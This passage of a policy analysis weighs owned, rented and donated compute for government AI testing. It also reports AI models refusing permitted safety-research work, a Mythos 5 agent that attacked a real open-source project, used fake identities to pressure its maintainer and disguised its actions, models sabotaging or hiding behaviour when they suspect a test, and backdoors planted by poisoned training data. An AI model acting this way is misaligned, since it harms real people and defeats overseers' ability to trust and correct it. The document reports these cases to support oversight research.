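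Neither list includes AI safety, and applicants are scored on how well they fit the list. A safety researcher at a university can still present a project as work on new AI methods, apply for a small Gateway award or work with AISI. Start-ups have a slightly easier path, because Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" as an area of interest.

By its first anniversary, Isambard-AI had supported about 1,000 projects. The University of Bristol picked ten to publicise, and two of them were about AI safety, both with AISI's involvement. Safety probably accounts for less than a fifth of all the projects, since the university seems to have chosen the ten for variety. McIntosh-Smith describes health as the largest area of use. Safety's share of GPU-hours could be higher or lower than its share of projects, depending mostly on the size of AISI's track.

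Subtracting the known awards from the total doesn't show how much goes to safety. The 2026 call accounts for a sixth of a year's capacity, and six start-up awards at the maximum would take another eighth. The remainder includes AISI, but also the earlier calls, hundreds of small projects, the university's own allocation and time lost to maintenance. The public record is consistent with a safety share of anywhere from 1 or 2 percent to about a fifth.

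The UK is the clearest case of a government reserving research compute for testing AI. Nagar and Eaves describe the American, Chinese and European schemes mainly as support for universities, and in some cases for companies. Where governments reserve no time for testing, safety researchers compete with medical researchers and physicists for the same hours, and the reviewers usually come from other fields.

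### Are the schemes too small to matter?

Nagar and Eaves consider the American programmes too small even for the large universities. Every call for time on Isambard-AI so far has attracted more applications than it could satisfy, but this is weak evidence for their view, because people nearly always ask for more of something valuable that is free. Excess demand doesn't show how much good the next thousand GPUs would do.

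Isambard-AI is small compared with the companies' data centres. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tracker, uses Epoch AI's figure of about 4.1 million H100-equivalents for the large American data centres that Epoch follows, and Isambard-AI is equal to 0.13 percent of that.

AIRR's planned expansion probably won't close the gap with the leading company systems. Its target of twentyfold growth in five years works out to about 1.8-fold a year. If the leading company systems keep up their earlier pace of 2.7-fold a year, they will be about 140 times as powerful after five years. Relative to them, AIRR would then be about one-seventh as powerful as it was at the start, even if it met its target.

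A research resource on this scale is too small for a country that hopes to build the most capable models, which requires keeping up with the companies. But evaluation and fine-tuning need only a few hundred GPUs, however many the companies own. If Isambard-AI's full capacity for a year were split equally among 1,000 projects, each would get almost 48,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for four rounds of long cyber tests and more than most university departments could afford to rent.

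A machine's size also matters less if its managers concentrate the time on fewer projects. The UK government's principle for AIRR is "inclusivity, but not equality", which means large allocations for the most promising projects. The maximum award in its calls for larger projects rose from 150,000 GPU-hours in the round that closed in January 2026 to 1.4 million in the next. McIntosh-Smith argues that the machine gave researchers in Britain their first way to train a large language model on public equipment.

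However, concentrating computing time on a few projects can hurt safety research, because reviewers who want big scientific successes may pass over a study whose best outcome is to find nothing wrong. Reserving a share of the time for safety work would protect it better than building a larger machine.

### Do they mainly subsidise chip and cloud companies?

Public compute schemes send a lot of public money to a few suppliers. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners in AIRR, alongside the government and the two universities. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in 2021 that the planned NAIRR would deepen universities' dependence on the large technology companies. Donated credits can also deepen that dependence. A researcher who spends two years on one company's cloud writes software for it, and may use the next grant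 to pay that company's full price.

Buying a machine is different from giving its maker a subsidy, because the public gets the machine at a market price. Public machines can even take business from cloud companies, if the users would otherwise have rented from them. The government is also buying from several chipmakers. It bought Nvidia chips for Bristol and first Intel and then AMD chips for Cambridge, and the roadmap requires a diversity of suppliers. This weakens any one chipmaker's hold but makes extra work for users who move software between the machines. Public machines can also depend on suppliers in less visible ways. In Williams and Alam's 2024 design, for example, Amazon's cloud managed the accounts of Isambard-AI's administrators.

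The criticism that public compute is a subsidy is stronger when the time goes to companies. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that the government gave Cosine, a London start-up, 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model. Renting that much would cost $1 million to $1.5 million. In return, the government's fund got an option to join Cosine's next funding round. The fund also has a right of first refusal on later investment in several other start-ups that received time.

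These awards fit badly with the original terms of the grant, which bar commercial use and require users to share useful results with the public. The university still publishes both conditions. The start-ups may have separate agreements, and the government could argue that developing a model isn't yet commercial use. But Nagar and Eaves's main argument for public compute is that research benefits many people who never pay for it, so private investors fund too little of it. That argument is much stronger for a published safety study than for a company's own coding model.

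AISI's track is the hardest part of AIRR to describe as a subsidy for vendors. The government needs the test results for its own decisions, and the machine's suppliers would earn the same if a start-up used the hours instead.

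## Should a government own its compute, reserve it or borrow it?

Owning a cluster makes the most sense if it will be busy most of the time or has to hold a company's model weights. For occasional tests, a government can usually rent GPUs or use the developer's servers for less. In between, the choice depends on rental prices, which rose sharply in 2026, and on how far the government trusts its supplier.

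A testing body has four main ways to get compute. It can buy a cluster, reserve capacity from a cloud company, accept donated credits or machine time, or run its tests on the model developer's systems. The table compares them for 512 GPUs, the upper end of the CAISI+ memo's estimate.

| | Owned cluster | Reserved cloud capacity | Donated credits or time | Developer's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
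| Cost over four years | About $60 million | $90 million to $262 million at full use, $27 million to $79 million at 30 percent | Little cash | Token fees, or nothing |
| Speed | Months, or years for a highly secure site | Weeks, if the provider has GPUs to spare | Once the donor agrees | Days |
| Security of weights | As good as the government is willing to pay for | The cloud provider's usual level | The donor's usual level | The developer's usual level, with no second copy to steal |
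| Independence | Highest, though the developer must still supply the model | Good until the contract ends | Weak | Weakest |
| Ageing | The government is left with old chips | It can switch to newer chips at each renewal | The donor chooses the chips | The developer replaces the chips |

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips, the top of the company's range until its Vera Rubin chips arrive. Each B300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so 512 would fill just over seven racks and draw about a megawatt.

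Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) estimates from recent purchase orders that an NVL72 rack costs about $5 million, or $5.68 million once installed in an existing data centre. Space, cooling and power add about $318,000 a year. These figures leave out storage, the main network and staff, so the table below adds a rough allowance for each.

| Item | Cost over four years | Basis |
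|---|---|---|
| Installed racks | $40.4 million | $5.68 million per 72 GPUs |
| Space, cooling and power | $9.0 million | $318,000 per rack per year |
| Storage and main network | $4.0 million | Assumed to be 10 percent of the installed racks |
| Staff | $6.8 million | Assumed to be five people at $342,000 a year, the figure in Egan and colleagues' CAISI budget |
| Total | About $60 million | |

If it ran continuously for four years, the cluster would supply 17.9 million GPU-hours at about $3.36 each. At 30 percent use, the total cost would be almost the same, so each useful hour would cost about $11.20. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* estimates that the largest cloud companies can own the same chips for $2.31 an hour, so a government buying only 512 would pay a fair amount more per hour because of its small scale.

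Rental prices vary much more. In the next table, the rent at 30 percent use covers only the hours the testers need, except in the row for the three-year commitment. Every row uses a constant price for four years.

| Rental price in 2026 | Per GPU-hour | Cost at full use | Cost at 30 percent use | Owning is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, reserved blocks for US government users | $14.63 | $262 million | $79 million | 23 percent use |
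| Market estimate, late November | $10.85 | $195 million | $58 million | 31 percent use |
| AWS, three-year commitment | $7.69 | $138 million | $138 million | Any level of use |
| Index of smaller cloud firms, October | $6.71 | $120 million | $36 million | 50 percent use |
| SemiAnalysis retail estimate | $5.00 | $90 million | $27 million | 67 percent use |

The first price comes from Amazon Web Services' price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The others come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* (May), IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025, updated October 2026) and SemiAnalysis.

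At full use, renting compute costs from 1.5 to more than 4 times as much as owning it. At 30 percent use, renting could cost anywhere from less than half as much as owning to nearly a third more, depending on the supplier. Thirty percent of a year is about 110 days, or three to four 30-day tests.

Owning could probably cost less than in the example. IntuitionLabs puts the price of a server with eight B300s at $300,000 to $350,000, so 64 servers would cost $19 million to $22 million, against about $36 million for the same number of GPUs in racks. Each rack links its 72 GPUs closely enough to run very large models efficiently, but a testing body that doesn't need this could save $13 million or more by buying the servers.

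The $2 to $3 per GPU-hour used in earlier examples is the price of an H100, which was $2.82 in the October index. A B300 does about 2.5 times the work, so the $6.71 in the table is equivalent to about $2.70 per H100-hour. The AWS government price is more than twice that. A round of cyber tests that needs 10,800 H100-hours would take about 4,300 B300-hours and cost $63,000 at the AWS government price, compared with $39,000 through an API at $1 per million tokens. A testing body that doesn't need the weights would therefore do better to pay for tokens.

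An earlier comparison, made in 2021 by Ho, King and colleagues at Stanford University, came out the same way. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, their blueprint for a national research cloud, compared the cost of Summit, then Oak Ridge's largest supercomputer, with the cost of renting similar hardware from Amazon for five years. Renting cost several times as much if the machine was always busy and more than twice as much if demand fluctuated. The paper recommended paying for commercial cloud time at first, because it was quick, while the government tried out a machine of its own. Summit had more than 27,000 GPUs, so it benefited from economies of scale that a cluster of 512 would not have.

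The government also partly controls how much its cluster is used. Between tests, an owned cluster can run fine-tuning experiments or serve university researchers. Igoe's *Ownership vs Rental*, a cost model for a possible Irish national cluster of 800 GPUs, assumes the machine would be busy 65 percent of the time. At that rate, the 512 GPUs in the example would each cost about $5.20 per hour of use, less than every rental price in the table except the cheapest. But outsiders can't easily use the idle time on a machine built to protect company secrets.

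### Shortages and ageing

Renting is fast only when GPUs are available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in spring 2026 customers struggled to find even 64 GPUs, and some paid $14 an hour for each of Amazon's B200s, an earlier chip in the B300's family.

Reserving compute in advance helps. In June AWS began letting government users reserve one to 64 servers, at the prices given above, up to eight weeks ahead and for up to six months (AWS 2026). Sixty-four servers contain 512 GPUs, the same number as the cluster in the example, so an American testing body could rent the whole cluster without buying hardware. It would pay about $5.4 million for 30 days, slightly more than the annual compute budget that Egan and colleagues propose for CAISI. Six months would cost about $33 million, payable up front.

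Reservations don't protect a testing body against future price rises, because each new booking is charged at the current rate. AWS raised its GPU reservation prices by about 20 percent on 1 July, its second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). A three-year commitment fixes the price, but the testing body pays for every hour, whether it uses it or not.

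The main argument against buying is usually that chips age. A government that bought H100s in 2023 now owns chips with less than half the speed of a B300. But old chips have held their value well in the current shortage. AWS charged $3.93 an hour for a reserved H100 in Ohio in March 2025 and charges $5.19 now. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier. An owner could probably resell the cluster for a meaningful sum after four years, which the example doesn't include. If the shortage ended, resale values would fall along with rents.

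Old chips are less of a problem for testing AI than for racing to build better models, because a tester can make up for a slower chip by running it longer. Memory is a harder limit, because a new model may be too large to run well on a cluster chosen years earlier. The building's power supply can also become inadequate. A B300 rack draws up to 140 kilowatts and Data Gravity expects Vera Rubin racks to need about 250, so a government might have to refit the site before it could replace the machines.

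### What donated compute costs

Credits cost a public body almost nothing in cash and often cost the donor much less than their face value. At the AWS government price, $1 million in credits buys about 68,000 B300-hours. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, providing those hours would cost a large cloud company roughly $160,000. The donor also gives up what other customers would have paid for the hours, which matters more in a shortage.

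This makes credits an inexpensive way for a company to support research but a poor basis for a testing body. A donor that dislikes a test result can give less next time without cancelling anything. Even if it never does, staff who need the next donation may hesitate to publish something embarrassing. Credits are better for academic work, where losing them would delay a paper but wouldn't leave the government unable to judge a dangerous model.

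Testing on the developer's own systems is cheaper still and may be getting cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell this year while GPU rents rose. As token prices fall, it becomes harder to justify a cluster for tests that can run through an API. The main reason to have a cluster is then to run tests that need the model's weights, which create the worst security problem.

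### Why weights make a testing body a target

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and the developer's filters and monitoring, and gets what RAND called a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels by the attackers a site could withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal groups, SL4 the routine operations of the leading state hackers, and SL5 those hackers' highest-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at that level as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

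Ordinary data centres depend on remote administration, frequent software updates, parts from many suppliers and large numbers of staff, and each of these gives spies a way in. The SL5 Task Force, a group of more than 50 people from AI companies, government, data centres and chip suppliers, is writing a plan that covers all of these routes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the threats as cyber attacks, physical attacks, disloyal staff and tampering in the supply chain. Official guidance for AI data centres is at an earlier stage. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued a draft analysing the threats that future guidelines will have to address.

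Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer. If a test site held a second copy with the same risk, the chance of theft from at least one site would rise to 19 percent. If the test site's own risk were only 2 percent, the combined chance would be about 12 percent. A secure test site therefore adds little risk, but it can't make up for weak security at the developer.

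This is why the CAISI+ memo recommends splitting the work between a small SL5 site and the DOE laboratories. Because the SL5 site would take so long to build, the memo calls for CAISI to arrange temporary access to the laboratories' classified machines within the first six months. That looks more realistic now than it did in mid-2025, because OpenAI's models have since run on Venado at Los Alamos.

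The split is hard to apply because testers have to decide how sensitive a test is before they run it, and sometimes only the result shows that the model was dangerous. They could sensibly start unfamiliar frontier models at the secure site and move them to an ordinary machine once the early results are reassuring, but then most new models would begin at the site with the least capacity.

An SL5 site is also hard to build and awkward to use. In 2024 Zelikow and colleagues expected the most dangerous evaluation work to need SL5 and quoted RAND's view that SL5 was not feasible without substantial government help. Institute for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach it. The centre RAND has since designed relies on existing technology, but would have only limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access.

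Those limits would inconvenience testers, who change their tools constantly. Agents also need simulated networks, software packages and sometimes the internet. At a site with fixed software, each change would need a security review, so a small fix could take days of a 30-day testing window. Such a site would suit a settled set of tests, such as classified questions about nuclear weapons, better than open-ended research into how a model fails.

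Time is the other limit. Thiergart and colleagues' standard focuses on requirements that builders must plan for years ahead, so a government that waits for a theft or a frightening test result before it starts will have to manage the emergency with the machines and buildings it already has.

### Testing without either side seeing the other's secrets

Google DeepMind has tried a method that could make some of this unnecessary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) describes a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the test questions.

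The method relies on an enclave, a sealed area of a computer that runs code on data the computer's operators can't read. Before sending anything secret, each side checks cryptographic evidence that the enclave is running the agreed program. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The program runs the model on the questions and releases only the results that both sides have agreed to release.

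OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how each party submitted and approved code through the non-profit's software. AVERI, one of the evaluators, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own questions. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AISI had used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset), so neither side risked revealing anything confidential.

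The attraction for a government is that it could test a developer's model with secret questions without building a secure facility to hold the model. The developer would also be unable to train its next model on the questions. Google promised not to log outside testers' prompts, but the testers had no way to check.

The pilot is still a small step. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper, faster models and was already more than a year old. The test involved sending questions and reading answers, which is much simpler than running an agent for days on a simulated network. The enclaves ran in Google's cloud, so Google could have refused or ended the test at any time. The evaluators also had to trust that the hardware worked as designed. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat an enclave's protection, so enclaves are no substitute for SL5 against a determined state. Both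 accounts of the pilot come from organisations that helped run it.

The method could also work on a government machine. The developer would send encrypted weights to a public cluster, and the officials running it could test the model without being able to copy it. That would give the tester control of the hardware and might persuade a reluctant company to take part. It would not suit every test, because a researcher who wants to inspect or retrain a model freely needs much more than a list of approved results. The more an approved program reveals about the model, the less the enclave protects it.

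### Claims on private compute in an emergency

A government that owns a small cluster could still need much more compute in a crisis, for instance to test whether attackers could use a stolen model against thousands of systems at once. Existing law may let the US government take priority over a company's other customers.

According to Zelikow and colleagues, Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put defence work first in line for chips, network equipment, energy and software, and even make exclusive claims on them. The president could, for instance, redirect part of Nvidia's production. Another provision gives the president wide powers to demand information about what companies are doing. Zelikow and colleagues add that their proposed partnership shouldn't rely too heavily on nationalisation or "blunt coercion", because the government also needs the companies' skilled staff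 and willing cooperation.

That caution seems right. A priority claim can put the government at the front of the queue for GPUs, but a testing team also needs a prepared and secure place to use them, software that works on that hardware and a model to run. Congress also grants most of the Act's powers for only a few years at a time, so any plan that relies on them needs Congress to keep renewing them.

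Emergency powers are also out of proportion to a testing body's ordinary needs, since it can find 512 GPUs without a Korean War-era law. The law would matter more for training a deliberately harmful model for study, or for a large defensive effort that needed tens of thousands of GPUs within days.

Agreements signed in advance, like those the AI Action Plan recommends for the Defense Department, would be faster and less confrontational than an order. But the plan recommends them mainly for a major military conflict. If the emergency were a misaligned model instead, CAISI would have to ask the Defense Department for some of its capacity.

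The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is the closest precedent for civilian use. In March 2020 the White House, DOE and IBM brought together government laboratories, universities and technology companies, which voluntarily offered free supercomputer time for research on the virus. More than 40 organisations eventually joined. Researchers sent in short proposals, and a panel matched the accepted ones with suitable machines.

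In 2021 a White House science council proposed making the arrangement permanent as a National Strategic Computing Reserve. Members would agree on roles, contracts and procedures before the next emergency and practise using them. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists memo suggested that CAISI+ talk to the reserve's organisers about extra capacity in an AI crisis. The reserve was still only a pilot programme then, so a testing body shouldn't rely on it for an urgent evaluation.

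The precedent is also less encouraging for an AI emergency, because in 2020 the companies had spare machines and no reason to fear research on a virus. This time the largest clusters might belong to the companies whose models had caused the emergency, or to their suppliers, and the GPUs would be busy with paying customers' work. Reserved capacity under an ordinary contract, like the blocks that AWS now sells to government users, is less ambitious than a national reserve, but a testing body can buy it today.

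### When the government and a supplier fall out

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how quickly such relationships can break down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

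Two courts have since ruled differently on related orders. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

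Owning the hardware would not have prevented this dispute, which was about what the military could do with Claude. If the chips had belonged to the Pentagon instead of Amazon, Anthropic could still have insisted on license restrictions that the government would not accept.

The Pentagon would have had less to fear from the supplier, though, if it had owned its machine and held a copy of the weights. Anthropic could not have altered or withdrawn a copy running on an isolated government network, which would have addressed much of the concern that the majority accepted. The Pentagon could have kept running that copy during the dispute if its contract allowed. But it would have received no newer versions, and a frontier model that isn't updated falls behind within months. Open-weight models would have been a safer fallback, since no company could withdraw them.

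A dispute between a government and an AI company could cut testers off from a model that millions of people are still using. A company that is fighting one department in court may stop cooperating voluntarily with another, and a government that is angry with a company may forbid its agencies to deal with it. Owned GPUs would let testers go on examining any weights they already had, but not the next release. The government could reduce the risk at little cost by putting its testing agreements under a different contract and agency from military procurement, and by stating in them that testing continues during any other dispute.

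## What would it be worth if AI systems turn out to be misaligned?

If AI systems turn out to be misaligned, government-controlled compute would be most useful for training experimental models and for running tests too dangerous for a networked computer. It would be less useful for evaluating companies' newest models, because testers of those models mainly lack information and good methods.

### Why outsiders might need their own machine

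The developer of a misaligned model may be slow to notice the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, describes misconduct by Claude Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own cyber tests. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed it, because the model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable. A developer also has a commercial interest in concluding that its model is aligned.

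A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends, so outsiders who read only its answers can be fooled. It helps if they can also read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, which companies often hide, and examine the calculations inside it, which usually requires access to its weights.

Researchers also need to know whether their methods for finding hidden faults work. They can try them on a model with a known fault, but they usually have to train that model themselves. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists one such exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of catching models that underperform on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases one of its arguments for low risk on the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". Outsiders would have to do similar training to check that argument.

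One reason to do this work on a public machine is that a developer hosting it could decide which faults the researchers looked for. But the earlier steps of the argument don't require a public machine. Järviniemi and colleagues read the full reasoning of every model they studied, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with the cyber safeguards off. They needed the companies' cooperation to do this, but they didn't need their own GPUs.

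### What public compute has produced

The clearest example is an experiment that Geodesic Research, a safety group in Cambridge, ran with AISI on Isambard-AI. The text used to train models includes many stories and papers about AI that lies, seeks power or resists being switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model trained on such text learns to behave that way when told that it is an AI.

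Nobody can settle this by testing a finished commercial model, because its training data are secret and already fixed. The team therefore compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens but with different material about AI. The first version was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the team replaced most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the documents, with other text. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented articles, papers and fiction in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved badly (third version) or well (fourth).

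The team then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One was whether the model, when designing its successor, would make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer.

| What the model read about AI | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
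| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The invented stories covered the same situations as the article questions, so a model could have done well on those questions by imitation. The team wrote no stories for the textbook questions, but the good examples helped just as much on them. The bad examples made no difference.

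The good examples still had an effect after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary version. The version given bad examples throughout training ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, possibly because a fault that a model has learned clearly is easier to train away. However, bad examples added only near the end of training had a lasting effect.

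Developers could use the method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding good examples only at the end of training, as about 0.1 percent of the text, worked almost as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. The method lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's invented stories in its experiments, according to the University of Bristol.

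The result is encouraging but limited, because these models are far behind the frontier and a choice between two written answers is weak evidence of what an agent with tools would do.

Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, equivalent to 39 hours on 512 GPUs, and would cost $40,000 to $60,000 at the rental price used earlier. The team couldn't afford to repeat its runs with different random starting points, so it can't say how much of a small difference, such as 45 against 51 percent, is due to chance. Ten runs of each of the four versions would take 800,000 GPU-hours, which is about six days on the whole of Isambard-AI and a little over half the largest award in the machine's 2026 open call. More compute would clearly have improved the evidence here.

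Tice and colleagues also thank Cambridge Inference and Lindley Lentati for their support, so Isambard-AI may not have supplied all the hours.

A second study on Isambard-AI, by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concerned backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that someone plants in a model through its training data. The team found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Researchers had assumed that a larger model would need proportionally more. The team had to train models of several sizes on poisoned data, which outsiders can't do through an API.

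### Testing for sabotage through an API

AISI's tests of finished commercial models have needed much less hardware. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. The researchers told each model it was a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help change, improve or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

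Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to help, for example with research on making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text for the paper. The researchers point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, which their tests would miss.

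Their paper doesn't name the computers they used. All the models were closed, including the one that simulated the users, so they almost certainly ran on the developers' or cloud companies' servers. To make the tests realistic, the team copied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by studying the requests it sends to Anthropic's API. AISI would have had almost no use for its own cluster in this work. The team did lack access to GPT-5's reasoning, which only OpenAI could have provided.

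AISI later tested newer Claude models, in part by placing them partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a secondhand summary by Clauday, reports that Claude Mythos Preview continued 7 percent of the time and the other models 0 to 4 percent. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning didn't match what it did. This is a reason to examine a model's internal calculations as well as its written reasoning, which requires access to the weights.

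### What holds this work back

METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's claims about its own models, and the difficulties METR had were not mainly about compute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

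Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. In November METR reviewed a different section of the report, on AI that automates AI research, with much more access, including extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews are only loosely comparable because they cover different risks, but both relied on what the company chose to share. A law that compelled disclosure, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, could do more for such reviews than a government computing cluster.

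More chips also don't solve the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. In the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked directly, the models could usually tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, largely because the situations were unusual.

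A model can look safer than it is if it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 attacked much less than earlier Claude models, but they think this was partly because it was aware that it might be in an alignment test. A researcher with the model's weights could look for the internal signal associated with this suspicion, weaken it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This would require only a modest cluster, but also people who know how to do it.

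Egan and colleagues argue in their CNAS report that government testing bodies are short of skilled people. Tests for misalignment need a lot of expert judgement. AISI describes them as scientifically much harder than tests of ability, because the tester has to find out what a model *will* do when it gets the chance. For example, the sabotage team couldn't tune its automated grader properly because it had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on.

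Grant sizes give a rough idea of when compute becomes the limit. By February 2026 AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, had £27 million and its first 60 projects, or about £450,000 per project if split equally. One training run like Geodesic's would use a tenth of that or less, leaving most of the grant for salaries, but ten runs could use nearly all of it. Free public compute therefore matters most to researchers who train models from scratch, though they also need funding for their time to use it well.

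### When the test itself does harm

Testers can also cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attempt hacking challenges in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would.

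On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, by submitting malicious code to a real open-source project. It had created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone confronted it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

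The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. It later counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI found no resulting harm but thought that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

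The testers had made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where its instructions were correct.

Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. They started from a summary of Mythos 5's work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 additions, it still attacked every time. It mostly stopped only after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

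Five other models, out of the seven compared, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

An isolated site would have prevented all 19 actions, since each needed a connection to the outside world. It would also have prevented four other incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, because a wrong setting can't put a site online if it has no outside connection. In those incidents, the testers told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

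But government ownership would not have been enough. AISI ran the July test in its own research environment and chose to allow internet access, which it could have turned off without owning any GPUs. In an agent test, the model runs on GPUs, but the agent carries out its commands on ordinary computers. A testing body can seal off those computers and leave the model on the developer's servers, with one narrow link between the two. The July incident is therefore better evidence for strict network controls and live monitoring than for buying a cluster.

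Isolation also makes a test less realistic. A human attacker can look things up, download tools and write to people, so a model without these options may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers would have to bring in copies of software and websites and simulate people, and a model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation so often.

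A real connection doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. In July, Mythos 5 often concluded that the real people it was attacking were characters in the exercise. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too.

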